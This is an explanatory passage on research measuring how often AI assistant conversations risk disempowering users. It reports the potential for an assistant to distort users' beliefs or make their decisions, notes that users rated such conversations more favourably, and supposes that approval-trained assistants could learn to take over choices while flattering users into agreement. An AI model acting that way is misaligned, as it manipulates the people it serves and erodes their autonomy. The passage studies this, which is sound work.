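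### Whether users approve of what preserves their autonomy

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week of December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This is nearly the reverse of what Klyubin measured. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as empowered in this sense, unlike a millionaire whom a chatbot has deluded.

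Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user might repeatedly ask for the exact words to send to a partner and apparently send them unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still mean about 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

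The team also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user returning to say that she regretted a message because it hadn't sounded like her. They found signs of distorted action in 0.018 per cent of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it. The classification is also fairly rough. Over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so Claude could still rate a case severe when a person would rate it moderate.

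Sharma and colleagues then found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation. They also found that a model trained to predict which responses are helpful, honest and harmless sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. Because developers use people's ratings and preferences to train assistants, an assistant that maximised approval could learn to take over decisions that its users would later wish they had made themselves.

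The ratings don't prove that users were wrong to approve. Some people want to hand over decisions. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of participants were willing to pay to avoid choosing between lottery tickets. Sharma and colleagues accept that the pattern could reflect a robust desire to defer, and they don't regard deference as disempowering in itself. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But a rating given on the spot doesn't show whether the user has thought about it and prefers to delegate, or whether the assistant has flattered them into agreeing.

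The programmers in Ellis and colleagues' study, by contrast, preferred the assistant that left more decisions to them. The difference may be due to how quickly people discover a mistake. A programmer who accepts too much code has to start deleting it within minutes, while someone who lets a chatbot write to her partner may not notice the harm for months. If so, approval should be a better guide to autonomy in work with quick, clear feedback than in personal matters, where Sharma and colleagues found most of the risk. Developers could test this by asking users again a month later whether they stand by what they did. That would bring the measure closer to Christman's idea of a choice that a person doesn't feel alienated from on reflection, though it would still miss anyone who had come to see the assistant's values as her own.
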